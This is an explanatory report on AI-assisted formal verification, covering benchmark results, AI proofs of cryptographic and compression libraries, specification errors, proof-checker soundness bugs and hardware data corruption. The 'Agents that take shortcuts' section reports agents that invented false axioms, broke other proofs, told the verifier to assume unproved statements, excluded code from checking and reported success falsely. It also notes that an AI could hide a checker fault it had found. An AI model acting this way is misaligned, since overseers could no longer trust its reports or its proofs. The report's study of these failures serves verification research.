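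| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Rust with Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

People often quote the middle column as if one AI had achieved it, but it pools the successes of all nine.

The models wrote plausible code easily but struggled with the proofs. Dafny was easiest partly because its whole numbers have no upper limit, while a Verus proof must handle overflow, as in the transfer program. In Lean, an expert sees the state of the proof after every step, but the models got feedback only five times per task. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

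Results have since improved sharply. CLEVER is a set of 161 small Lean problems, each with a description in words and a human-written reference specification. In its original 2025 evaluation, the best systems completed only one problem from start to finish. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models the reference specifications, and together the models solved 8%. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) then tested agents that could search Lean's libraries and respond to its error messages. Given the reference specifications, GPT-5.4 solved 105 of the 161 problems (65%).

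Many of the remaining failures occurred because about half of the benchmark's reference specifications were wrong. When the agents wrote their own specifications, Claude Opus 4.6 produced an acceptable specification, a program and a valid proof for 151 of the 157 solvable problems. The agents had more time and better tools than the systems in the 2025 evaluation, so the gain is not due to the models alone. The AI also initially judged which specifications were acceptable, although the researchers inspected its reasoning.

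Models solve fewer of the harder problems. *AlgoVeri* (2026) sets 77 classical algorithms, with the same specifications in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, solved 40.3% of them in Dafny.

A high score on an older test can also overstate what a model can do. DafnyBench removes the hints from a finished Dafny program, and the model must restore them. The best single model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% the following year. But the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that this tests local repairs and does not fully test whether a model can correct a bad specification or build proofs across a large codebase.

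### What the "Signal" result verified

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that the messaging app Signal uses for arithmetic on elliptic curves. In autumn 2026, Inc. Russia misreported this work as a verification of Signal's protocol, the set of rules by which two phones agree on keys and exchange messages. It said an AI tool had done in half a day, for under $500, a job that had previously taken three people five months. A protocol can use a correct result in the wrong place, so verifying the library does not show that the protocol is secure. In its plans for verifying Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation treats the protocols as a separate stage, with their own models of the protocol and the attacker.

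The library is still an impressive target, because it is production code and the AI did not change it. People wrote a contract for each public function, stating what the caller must ensure and what the function then guarantees. They also supplied the basic definitions, a trusted library with 48 axioms, and the order of the proofs. The AI wrote the intermediate statements and all the proofs that link the code to the contracts.

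Letting the AI write the intermediate statements was safe because the top-level contracts were fixed. A false or useless intermediate statement would leave the contracts unproved. At one point the AI wrote a false statement and corrected it after a machine-checked counterexample.

The run with Claude Fable 5 took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. Verus accepted the result, and the proofs were less than half as long as the human-written ones, measured in lines. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, also succeeded, but took 62.3 hours and cost $857.

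Sun and colleagues warn against comparing 11.4 hours directly with five months. The five months are calendar time, and the 11.4 hours began only after people had prepared everything the AI needed. The researchers had also tuned the system on the same library, in trials that cost $1,452. They expect a large saving in human effort but did not measure it. Two of them belong to &Truth, a startup that builds such tools.

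A second test used the ChaCha20 encryption code from another Rust library, which nobody had verified before. People first wrote a formal version of the public standard. The AI then completed the proof in 15 minutes for $4.14, though this was a much smaller job.

### Agents that take shortcuts

In the trials on curve25519-dalek, the agent had instructions not to invent axioms or break other parts of the library. It reported completing 97.1% of the work, but an audit then found that 11 of its proofs rested on invented axioms and that another five had broken proofs elsewhere.

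Ten of the 11 axioms were false. One was that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. This implies that all strings of bytes are equal, a contradiction from which one can prove anything.

The model could do the work honestly, since in a fresh session it proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45. Sun and colleagues blame very long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading its growing record. They also noticed that the agent never broke the one rule that software enforced, a ban on changing the specification.

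Sun and colleagues therefore replaced instructions with automatic checks. The system compares the list of axioms with the original, rejects changes to specifications, re-verifies every file the agent has edited, and rejects any round in which the agent reads old proofs from the code's history. Without these checks and the rest of the system, the same model spent $1,117 and announced that it had finished while seven errors remained. The logs also showed 38 attempts to look through the code's history. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their checks catch only the kinds of cheating they know about.

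*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes similar behaviour in a larger project. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote nearly all of a collection of security software in SPARK, a language for high-reliability systems, and SPARK's verifier proved 49,280 statements about the code. In one module, an agent could not prove some statements, so it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. Philipp forbade this, and the agent began to exclude pieces of code from verification instead. Philipp could not ban exclusions entirely, because some code, such as code that handles network connections, cannot be written in SPARK.

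Philipp estimates that the agents reduced the human supervision needed by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate rests on one comparison, in which a junior developer needed about six weeks for an encryption method called FrodoKEM and the agent needed about six hours of supervision for a comparable version. For most of the collection, including FrodoKEM, the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors but do not show that the program computes the right result.

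AI can also keep old proofs working. Ochem, an officer of a company that sells SPARK tools, had a seven-year-old proof that the latest verifier no longer accepted, although the code was still correct. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) reports that an agent repaired the proof in about an hour, compared with an estimated several days by hand. This was easier than writing a new proof because the code already contained most of the reasoning. But maintenance time still matters. According to Inc. Russia, Apple is cautious about updating its verified cryptographic library because audits take so long.

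In all these projects, AI did the proving. It had much less to do with the world model:

| Project | World model | Specification | Code | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | People | People | Mostly people |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Existing tools | People, with many AI translations | AI | AI |
| Sun and colleagues | Existing tools and a trusted library | People for the contracts, AI for the steps between | People | AI |
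| Philipp | Existing tools | AI, with human review | Almost all AI | AI |

### When the specification is wrong

SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers. It derives each session key by combining several values in a fixed order and scrambling the result. Philipp's agent swapped two of the values. The verifier still proved all 1,190 statements about the module, because none concerned the order. When the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent version, the connection appeared to open normally, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without revealing the error, because both would have computed the same wrong keys.

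People make such mistakes as well. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. In 15 cases, the specification used "and" where "if … then" was needed. For the transfer program, a reasonable specification is:

if b + t ≤ 255, then the total stays the same

The faulty version would be:

b + t ≤ 255, and the total stays the same

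No program can satisfy the second version, because whoever calls the program chooses b and t.

Trying to write a proof exposes an impossible specification like this one, but one that is too weak only makes the proof easier. In the CLEVER audit, the proof stage revealed only about half of the faulty specifications. For most of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. Bursuc and colleagues also found faulty specifications in a sample of successful solutions, where about 9% were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

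Some AI-written specifications check nothing about the real system. The essay *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* examines one for a system that shares security data. The specification defines an import as allowed if the policy accepts unsigned data or the data has a signature. It then checks that an import is not allowed if the policy rejects unsigned data and the data has no signature. This only restates the definition, so the check would pass whatever the real system did.

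June Andronick and Gerwin Klein run Proofcraft, a verification company, and Klein was the first author of the 2009 paper on seL4's proof. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security. As in the data-sharing example, the tool reports success the same way for an empty claim as for a useful one, and a developer who did not write the specification may not see the difference.

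The CLEVER results are a partial reply. Given examples and some guidance, Claude wrote acceptable specifications for 157 of the 161 problems, far more than the human-written references achieved. But each problem covered one small function already described in words, and some of those descriptions still had more than one reasonable reading. A hospital's record system may have no such description, and the hard part is finding out what the staff need.

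Developers have several ways to check a specification, and each misses something:

- **Compare it with another.** If two specifications written separately are provably equivalent, a slip in one of them is unlikely. But both may contain the same misreading. CLEVER's test also treats any two impossible specifications as equivalent, because no program satisfies either.
- **Test it on examples.** Sosso and colleagues cite an earlier automatic test that flagged 18 of CLEVER's specifications, far fewer than the 80 they found.
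- **Test the finished program against independent evidence.** In FrodoKEM, the agent's code was right for the smallest version of the method and wrong for the larger ones. Official test values for the larger versions revealed the error. The head of Antithesis, a software-testing company, told a similar story, according to Inc. Russia: its own tests found further faults in code after it had spent millions of dollars on formal verification.
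- **Have people read it.** This works best if the specification is short. ARIA is funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA planned to spend £18 million on a specialised AI for this kind of work but cancelled the plan in November 2025. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new general-purpose model had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities ARIA wanted to develop would probably arrive anyway. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the applicants.

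Under Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA moved funding to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. It also gave up its aim of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA now considers timely international agreement less likely and has turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

The £20 million call for proposals tests whether AI can make verified security software practical. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build it, and one independent "red team" to attack it. Work proceeds in eight-week cycles:

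1. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a declared specification under a declared threat model. The red team can watch.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break the component, and it reports every attempt.
3. For one week, the blue team studies the report and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

One of ARIA's example targets is an SSH server, including the part of the protocol that Philipp's agent got wrong. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for mistakes too. ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle, hundreds of times the cost of the final run on curve25519-dalek.

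The short cycles let ARIA raise its targets as AI improves. They also test parts of the work that a proof checker cannot check. If the proofs are valid, a successful attack must exploit a mistake in the specification, the threat model or the trusted computing base. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the red team has only a week for concentrated attacks on several systems at once. The attackers in DARPA's drone trial had six weeks for one system, and a real attacker can take much longer.

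ARIA also admits that it does not know how much AI will help, because that depends partly on how reliable and well aligned the models are. A checker stops an AI from passing off a false proof, but it cannot make the AI try hard or make it point out a flaw in the specification.

ARIA scheduled the first cycle for September 2026. In early December, it was still accepting proposals and had not announced the successful teams, and its programme page listed no results.

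## Interfaces that no one specified or proved

lean-zip is a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in early 2026. It reimplements zlib, a C library that countless programs use to shrink data and restore it. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how an engineer at the organisation behind Lean gave the job to Claude, with little guidance and no special training in theorem proving. Claude wrote a readable version of zlib in Lean, which passed the original library's tests, and then proved theorems about it.

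The main theorem is that if lean-zip compresses data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gigabyte), at any compression level, and then decompresses the result, it returns the original data. Claude needed some upper bound on size to complete the proof and chose one that worked; the file format doesn't impose this limit. In a later version, which Lean showed in June 2026, the caller sets the limit.

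This theorem covers every input to the compressor below the limit, but it covers the decompressor only on data that lean-zip has just compressed. It therefore doesn't cover the files an attacker would send, which no ordinary compressor would produce. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. The evidence that lean-zip can read other programs' files comes from the tests and from separate theorems about parts of the format.

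### 105,823,818 runs

In April 2026 Gopinathan, a programmer who works with Lean, had another Claude agent look for bugs in the library and described the result in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first deleted the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up if it learned that the code "had no bugs". The agent ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that feed a target huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. It also wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses in zlib. The fuzzers ran the library 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours.

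No memory errors were found in the code that Claude had proved correct. This is a good result, since C programs that handle compressed files have had such errors for decades. But the proofs are not the only reason for it, because the Lean language prevents most memory errors in unverified programs too.

The agent did find a way to crash the library. A ZIP archive holds compressed files, each with a header that gives its size. The agent made a 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory and crashed, whereas the ordinary `unzip` program first checks the header against the size of the archive. Claude had proved nothing about the part of lean-zip that reads these headers.

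The other fault was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that gives every Lean program its memory and its access to files. To store n bytes, the runtime needs another 24 for a header of its own, so it requests 24 + n. It computed this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps round at 2^64. If n is 2^64 − 1, the result is

(24 + 2^64 − 1) mod 2^64 = 23

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes, too few even for its own header, and copied the file's contents past the end of that space. Only the 24 largest of about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values of n cause this, but as with the transfer program, an attacker would try the largest values first. A 156-byte archive with 2^64 − 1 in its header was enough to trigger the overflow.

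The two faults need different repairs. The crash happened because nobody had specified what the archive reader should do with a false header. A proof that the reader extracts the right files would not have prevented the crash, since arrays in Lean's logic can have any length and memory never runs out. The specification would have to limit how much memory the reader may request.

The overflow came from the trusted computing base. Every theorem about lean-zip remained true, because an array of n bytes in Lean's logic always has room for n bytes. The developers fixed the runtime in *Lean 4.29.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) and added checks to similar sums elsewhere, so that a future overflow should crash the program instead of corrupting memory.

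Comparing the header with the archive's real size would have protected lean-zip from both files but left other Lean programs vulnerable, because every version of Lean up to that time had the overflow.

### A verified compiler and three verified distributed systems

Random testing had given a similar result for CompCert fifteen years earlier. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled programs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced that version was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested silently turned some valid programs into wrong code.

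In CompCert they found six such bugs in the front end, the part that reads the C program, which had no proof at the time. One of them affected this comparison:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but CompCert's output treated it as false.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field for a distance in memory, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The model omitted this limit, so the proof allowed CompCert to produce an invalid instruction with −44,432 in the field. The developers had assumed that the assembler would reject out-of-range values, and it did, so the mistake never led to a wrong program.

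Yang and colleagues found no wrong code in CompCert's verified passes after about six processor-years of testing. All the other compilers had bugs in the corresponding parts. CompCert's main developer then extended verification to some of the front end. In a reply to Regehr in *Trust, But Verify*, the CompCert side said that Csmith's programs also helped validate the formal definition of C on which the proofs depend.

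Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi's version of Raft, and Chapar, a verified data store that keeps copies on several computers. They found 16. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. They attributed the other 11 to the *shim layer*, which connects the proved program to the network, the disk and the rest of the machine. Here are some of those 11:

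| System | Assumption | What can happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | One read from the network returns a whole request | It returns part of the request | The server crashes |
| Verdi | A value sent by a client contains no line breaks | It contains one | The server may carry out extra commands |
| Verdi | The server will not stop between deleting its old backup and writing the new one | It stops | The data is lost |
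| Chapar | Each update arrives exactly once | The network drops or repeats it | Clients read outdated data |
| Verdi | There is always enough stack memory | One copy falls over 500,000 requests behind | The leading server crashes |

The function that ran out of stack memory had itself come from proved code. It builds a list of missing requests by calling itself once for each, and every call uses some of the stack, the memory where the program records unfinished calls. The logic of the Coq proof assistant sets no limit on these calls, so the function was correct in the model even though it crashed on the machine.

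IronFleet's specification did not require the service to carry out each request only once, which a company paying its suppliers through the service would want. The code did this anyway, much like the payment server that keeps a list of request numbers. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew of the gap and that their idea of correctness did not include this property.

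The tool that ran IronFleet's verifier also had a fault. It stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. It then accepted any program, including one with a plainly false assertion.

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for mistakes in the distributed protocols themselves and found none. They found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Those systems are much larger and have many more users, so the comparison is not a fair one. But protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and finding no mistakes in eight months of searching is good evidence that the proofs worked. The code responsible for most of the 16 bugs came to only a few hundred lines per system, a tiny part of what had to be assumed correct for the proofs to hold.

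### One function with two definitions

Every Lean function has a definition in the logic, which proofs use, and compiled code, which the processor runs. A theorem about lean-zip describes the running program only if the definitions and compiled code agree. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a function whose compiled code did not match its definition.

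The function cuts a piece out of a string. When the caller asked for one byte at an astronomically large position, the logical definition returned the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Trail of Bits used the string "a truly marvelous proof" and obtained two results:

- By the logical definition, the piece is the empty string.
- By running the compiled code, the piece is "a truly marvelous proof".

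Together they imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted a few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, compared with 13 million lines for Anthropic's real proof.

The kernel, Lean's core proof checker, had not made a mistake. The `native_decide` command, not the kernel, runs compiled code and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. The kernel only checks what follows from that axiom. Here the axiom was false, but Fermat's Last Theorem does follow from it, so each step was valid.

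Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. For the false proof, the list contained three standard axioms and one from `native_decide`. Breitner (2026) explains in *Heads up* that since February 2026, each `native_decide` result has appeared as its own axiom. Before that, all these results relied on one general axiom, and the kernel called the compiler. A reader can therefore see from the list that a proof depends on the compiler, but not that the compiler is wrong.

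People had noticed oddities in this part of Lean before. Cha (2024) reported asking for the first byte of a string of three Korean letters and getting all three back. The request made little sense, because each letter takes up three bytes, and a Lean developer replied that the rule was "garbage in, garbage out". That is reasonable for ordinary programming, but for a proof the logic and the compiled code have to give the same result even when the input is invalid.

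The Lean developers fixed the memory-safety part of the fault about three hours after the report and the disagreement five days later. A false theorem about Fermat harms nobody, but the same disagreement could make a true theorem about a useful program misleading. A proof that the program handles some strange input safely would rest on the logical definition, while the machine would run the other definition.

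### When nobody has the complete rules

Lean's developers could compare two definitions and decide which was right, but a lot of important software and hardware has no complete definition to start from.

The 1999 C standard lists 52 kinds of *unspecified* behaviour, where the compiler has a choice and a model can represent the options as a set of possibilities. It also lists 191 kinds of *undefined* behaviour, such as signed integer overflow, after which the program may do anything. An exact model must also allow anything after that point, so the only useful thing to prove is that the program never triggers undefined behaviour.

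Yang and colleagues show why the model can't just record what a compiler does in these cases. The compiler may exploit the undefined case differently each time. Several compilers of the time treated `(x+1) > x` as true for every signed number x, but computed the largest signed number plus one as the smallest signed number. If x is the largest number, then x + 1 is both greater than x and less than it, and no single rule for "+" predicts both results.

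A compiler once broke Google's Native Client, a sandbox that ran untrusted code inside a browser, by removing a safety check. During routine tidying of the source code, programmers had introduced the expression `1<<32`, which moves the bits of a 32-bit number 32 places to the left. C leaves the result undefined, so the compiler was permitted to replace the check with an instruction that does nothing, even though the check remained in the source code.

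The list of undefined behaviours in the 1999 C standard was incomplete. It did not explicitly include taking the remainder when the most negative signed integer is divided by −1, but most compilers treated that operation as undefined.

Processor manuals have similar gaps. Intel and AMD processors share an instruction that finds the lowest 1 in a binary number. If the number is zero, there is no 1 to find. For years Intel's manual left the result undefined in this case, while AMD's stated that the result register kept its old value. Even if an Intel chip behaved the same way in every test, a programmer who relied on AMD's rule would have had no guarantee, so the safe model allows any value.

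**Memory shared between cores.** Suppose x and y both start at 0, and two processor cores run these programs at the same time:

```
core 1:   x := 1     p := y
core 2:   y := 1     q := x
```

If the four steps happen one after another, in any of the six possible orders, p and q cannot both end up as 0. The last step must be a read, and both writes have happened by then, so the read returns 1.

Ordinary Intel and AMD processors break it. Each core puts its writes in a private queue before they reach the shared memory. Core 1 can therefore read y while its own write to x is still waiting, and core 2 can read x while its write to y is waiting, so both read 0. If x and y are flags that mean "I am using balance a", two copies of the transfer program can each see the other's flag as unset and both take the same 200 units. A *fence* instruction prevents this by making a core wait until its queue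 is empty before it reads.

A *weak memory model* defines which results such a processor allows. Intel's and AMD's manuals explained the rules in prose, with some small examples. Peter Sewell's group at Cambridge and its collaborators turned the prose into a formal model, then found that real processors did things the model did not allow. In 2009 they replaced it with x86-TSO, a model built around the queues, and tested it by running many short programs like the one above on real chips.

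When a chip's behavior contradicts the model, either one may be wrong. Similar tests on Arm's Cortex-A9 processor showed a core reading a new value from a memory location and then an older value from the same location. Arm decided that this was a fault in the chip, so the model stayed as it was, whereas the x86 model had to change.

**TCP/IP and file systems.** Sewell's group had already tried this method on TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP's official documents are in prose, and programs have to work with the existing implementations, whether or not these follow the documents. In 2005 the group published a formal specification of TCP and of the functions through which programs use it, based on the actual behavior of FreeBSD 4.6, Linux 2.4.20 and Windows XP.

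The researchers recorded the packets and function calls of real machines. A checking program then searched for a sequence of internal events that would let the specification produce the same record. If it found none, they worked out whether the specification was too strict or the implementation had a bug, corrected the specification where necessary, and tried again. This revealed several differences between the three systems.

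In 2015 the Cambridge researchers and their colleagues did the same for file systems with a model named SibylFS. They ran over 21,000 tests on about 40 combinations of operating system and file system, and found many differences and some serious flaws. For example, when a program tries to delete a directory with the function meant for files, Linux returns a different error code from the one given in the POSIX standard, which many operating systems follow. A model taken from the standard would predict the wrong code for Linux, so SibylFS has variants for POSIX, Linux, FreeBSD and Apple's OS X.

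Smaller formats need this work too. Senjak (2018) formalized the prose standard for DEFLATE, the compression method zlib uses, and tested the formal version in practice. Senjak also proved in Coq that decompression reverses compression, eight years before Claude did so in Lean.

In all these cases, modelling software is an empirical science. Researchers propose a model, look for observations that contradict it, and revise the model. Their tests are good at detecting when a model is too strict, because a real machine sooner or later does something the model forbids. They cannot detect when a model is too loose, so a specification of TCP that allowed every possible packet would pass every test.

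This is the right direction for safety, because leaving out real behaviour is the more serious error. But the tests find missing behaviour only if it occurs during testing. They also apply only to particular versions, and today's Linux may not handle TCP exactly as version 2.4.20 did.

### Proving more of the system

The most direct remedy is to extend the proofs, as CompCert's developer did after Csmith. De Moura hopes to rebuild the basic software that other software relies on, such as cryptography, databases and compilers, with a proof for each component. If two components are proved against the same specification of the interface between them, they will fit together. This would address many of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found. Each of the three systems they studied had a custom shim layer, so nobody could reuse one already tested or proved.

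Every extension of the proof ends at another interface, though. A proof of lean-zip's archive reader would still depend on the runtime. A proof of the runtime would depend on the C++ compiler and a definition of C++, and below that is the processor.

Developers can sometimes bypass a large component instead of verifying it. Amazon uses SampCert, a Lean library, to protect people's privacy by adding random noise to statistics. A custom program extracts SampCert's code for use without going through Lean's compiler, so users have to trust that program but not the compiler.

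### A second proof checker

The proof checker is the only software that every proof relies on. De Moura recommends keeping it to a few thousand lines and having other people write independent versions in different languages. Somebody gamed the checker five months after he wrote, in February 2026, that "a proof cannot be gamed".

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians have long believed the conjecture that a number always reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* A post-mortem by de Moura, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reports that Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short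 proof of a contradiction on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains how both checkers could fail. They had unrelated bugs, and a single proof can exploit both. The nanoda developers had fixed their bug shortly before, so its latest version would have rejected the disproof.

More faults came to light in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists several that could have let the kernel accept a contradiction:

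| Fault | Did nanoda have it too? |
|---|---|
| A test for whether something is a proposition gave the wrong answer in rare cases | Yes |
| The kernel's record of earlier comparisons could change the result of later ones | No |
| The runtime's 32-bit count of an object's uses could overflow, so that it freed memory still in use | No |

The last fault could occur only on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, could also produce wrong results inside the kernel. Checkers that do not use GMP would catch those errors.

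A second checker is worth having, but it helps less than a simple calculation suggests. If each of two checkers missed one false proof in a thousand, and their failures were independent, both would miss only one in a million. But both programs contained the same wrong test for propositions, so their failures were not independent. Someone who wants a false proof accepted will also look for one that both checkers miss, rather than submit proofs at random.

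How closely the programs are related also matters. A third checker, lean4lean, seems not to have had the fault that the other two shared. But according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, its developers derived it directly from the official kernel, and it probably shares some of the kernel's bugs. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, although they cite an older experiment in which separately written programs often failed together.

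Lean Kernel Arena now tests the checkers on collections of valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. People also use AI to look for faults. An OpenAI researcher reported the fault in the kernel's record of comparisons after using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different false proofs from it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) credits AI with finding three kernel faults, which the developers have fixed. An AI with this ability could also find a fault and not report it.

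Hardly anyone would trigger these bugs by accident, so they matter little to a mathematician who makes honest mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore gives separate advice for honest and possibly malicious proofs. Guaranteed-safe AI requires protection against malicious proofs because it involves accepting proofs from an untrusted AI. One precaution is to run the checker as a separate process that the AI's code cannot touch. This would have blocked another kernel bug from July, described in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), but not the one behind the Collatz disproof.

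### Testing what the proof assumes

Developers can at least test the assumptions that remain unproved. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the parts around the verified code. It repeats and reorders network packets, interrupts disk writes halfway and makes the operating system return errors. It also tests the verifier by giving it programs that should fail verification and checking that they do.

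The toolkit can also look for weak specifications by disabling small parts of a program at random and running the verifier again. If the program still passes, either the disabled part was unnecessary or the specification fails to require it. In IronFleet, this exposed the missing rule against repeating requests. It took an average of 18 attempts on one function and 8,015 on another.

The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The researchers designed it after finding those bugs, so this figure measures how well it recognises known kinds of mistake, not how many new ones it would find. One bug it misses is the stack overflow, because its tests do not measure how much memory the proved code uses. Fonseca and colleagues suggest monitoring memory use during tests and comparing it with what the developers expect, but this requires developers to have considered memory use beforehand.

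## Hardware faults: when the machine departs from its instruction set

Every proof about software assumes that the processor executes each instruction as the instruction set defines it, and that memory returns what the program last stored there. Suppose the transfer program has just finished and balance b holds 100, which is 01100100 in binary. If the first bit flips, b becomes 228, and the total changes even though no instruction changed it. The theorem that transfers conserve the total is still true, but its assumption about memory no longer holds.

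Hardware departs from its definition in four main ways:

- **Random bit flips:** a particle, often from a cosmic ray, disturbs the charge in a circuit and changes a bit. The chip itself is unharmed.
- **Manufacturing defects:** one particular chip computes some results wrongly, perhaps only for certain inputs or at certain temperatures.
- **Design errors:** every chip of a given model makes the same mistake.
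- **Provoked disturbance:** an attacker's program uses the hardware in a permitted but unusual way that makes it fail.

Nondeterminism, which copes well with an unreliable network, is little help here. If any bit may flip at any moment, the program's own instructions may change, and almost nothing is provable. Engineers have to limit the faults (for example, to one flipped bit per block of memory between checks) or give them a probability. If a proof shows that a program always meets its specification on working hardware, then

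P(program breaks its specification) ≤ P(hardware departs from its definition during the run)

Evidence about the right-hand side has to come from real machines.

### Chips that are wrong without any warning

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, a 2021 paper by engineers at Facebook (now Meta), describes a processor core that computed 1.1^53 as 0 instead of about 156. A program used this calculation to work out the size of a compressed file and skipped files of size 0, so data went missing from a database. *Silent data corruption* means a wrong result like this one, with no crash or error message.

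Google published a similar report the same year, *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), which blamed the faults on small manufacturing defects. Both companies found a few bad cores per several thousand machines.

Later figures are no better. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres are defective despite passing the manufacturer's tests, compared with an industry target of at most 500. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 types of machine. Newer generations were not clearly better. Meta (2025) also puts silent corruption at about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for random bit flips.

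A faulty chip can compute correctly nearly all the time. In Google's tests, the median faulty processor gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. If the errors came at random, a week of continuous testing would miss such a chip 87% of the time. On one type of server, a few days of testing before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually found.

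Meta (2022) reported that quick tests run alongside normal work could find 70% of its data corruptions within 15 days. Finding the other 30% required longer tests, which machines run during maintenance.

### Wrong answers during AI training

Training a large AI model involves thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. If one chip in a thousand silently corrupts data, a cluster of 10,000 would have about ten such chips, and the chance of it having none is below 0.01%. At Google, the median faulty AI accelerator made an error about every six and a half weeks during training. Ten chips with that error rate would together produce an error every four or five days.

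Actual training runs have shown similar rates. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's figures for a run on 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), which imply about one silent corruption every eight days. Google sees one every week or two in its clusters.

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint. In six of them, the model's error suddenly jumped, at a different step each time. The other four ran normally. A software bug would usually appear at the same step, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually found a defective GPU.

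Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many failed only on particular operations and data. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. The faulty GPU with the lowest error rate gave a wrong result once in every 100 million repetitions of the work that had exposed it.

ByteDance now looks for these faults by repeating the suspect calculation on other GPUs. Its engineers set the order of every operation, so that healthy GPUs with the same inputs produce the same bits. Any difference then points to faulty hardware. This slowed training by less than 0.01%, and ByteDance has used the method to deal with 40 incidents.

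*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that hardware faults can produce invalid numbers, sudden jumps in error and permanent differences in the trained model. Repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious largely solved the problem for models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. But some faults don't look suspicious. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 71% of the faults that researchers introduced into one model and 63% in another. It caught fewer than half of the faults that altered only ten numbers.

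A guarantee that holds whatever the AI does, such as a sandbox proof, does not depend on how well the AI's training went. But the sandbox and the proof checker also run on chips, and a faulty core could cause the checker to accept an invalid proof. Checking is quick, so a developer can repeat it on several machines.

### Mistakes in the design

Repeating a calculation does not help if all the machines have the same flaw. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. It computed 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The division circuit relied on a table of digits, and five entries were missing. Intel set aside 475 million dollars to deal with the problem, and chip makers have since used formal proof much more for arithmetic circuits.

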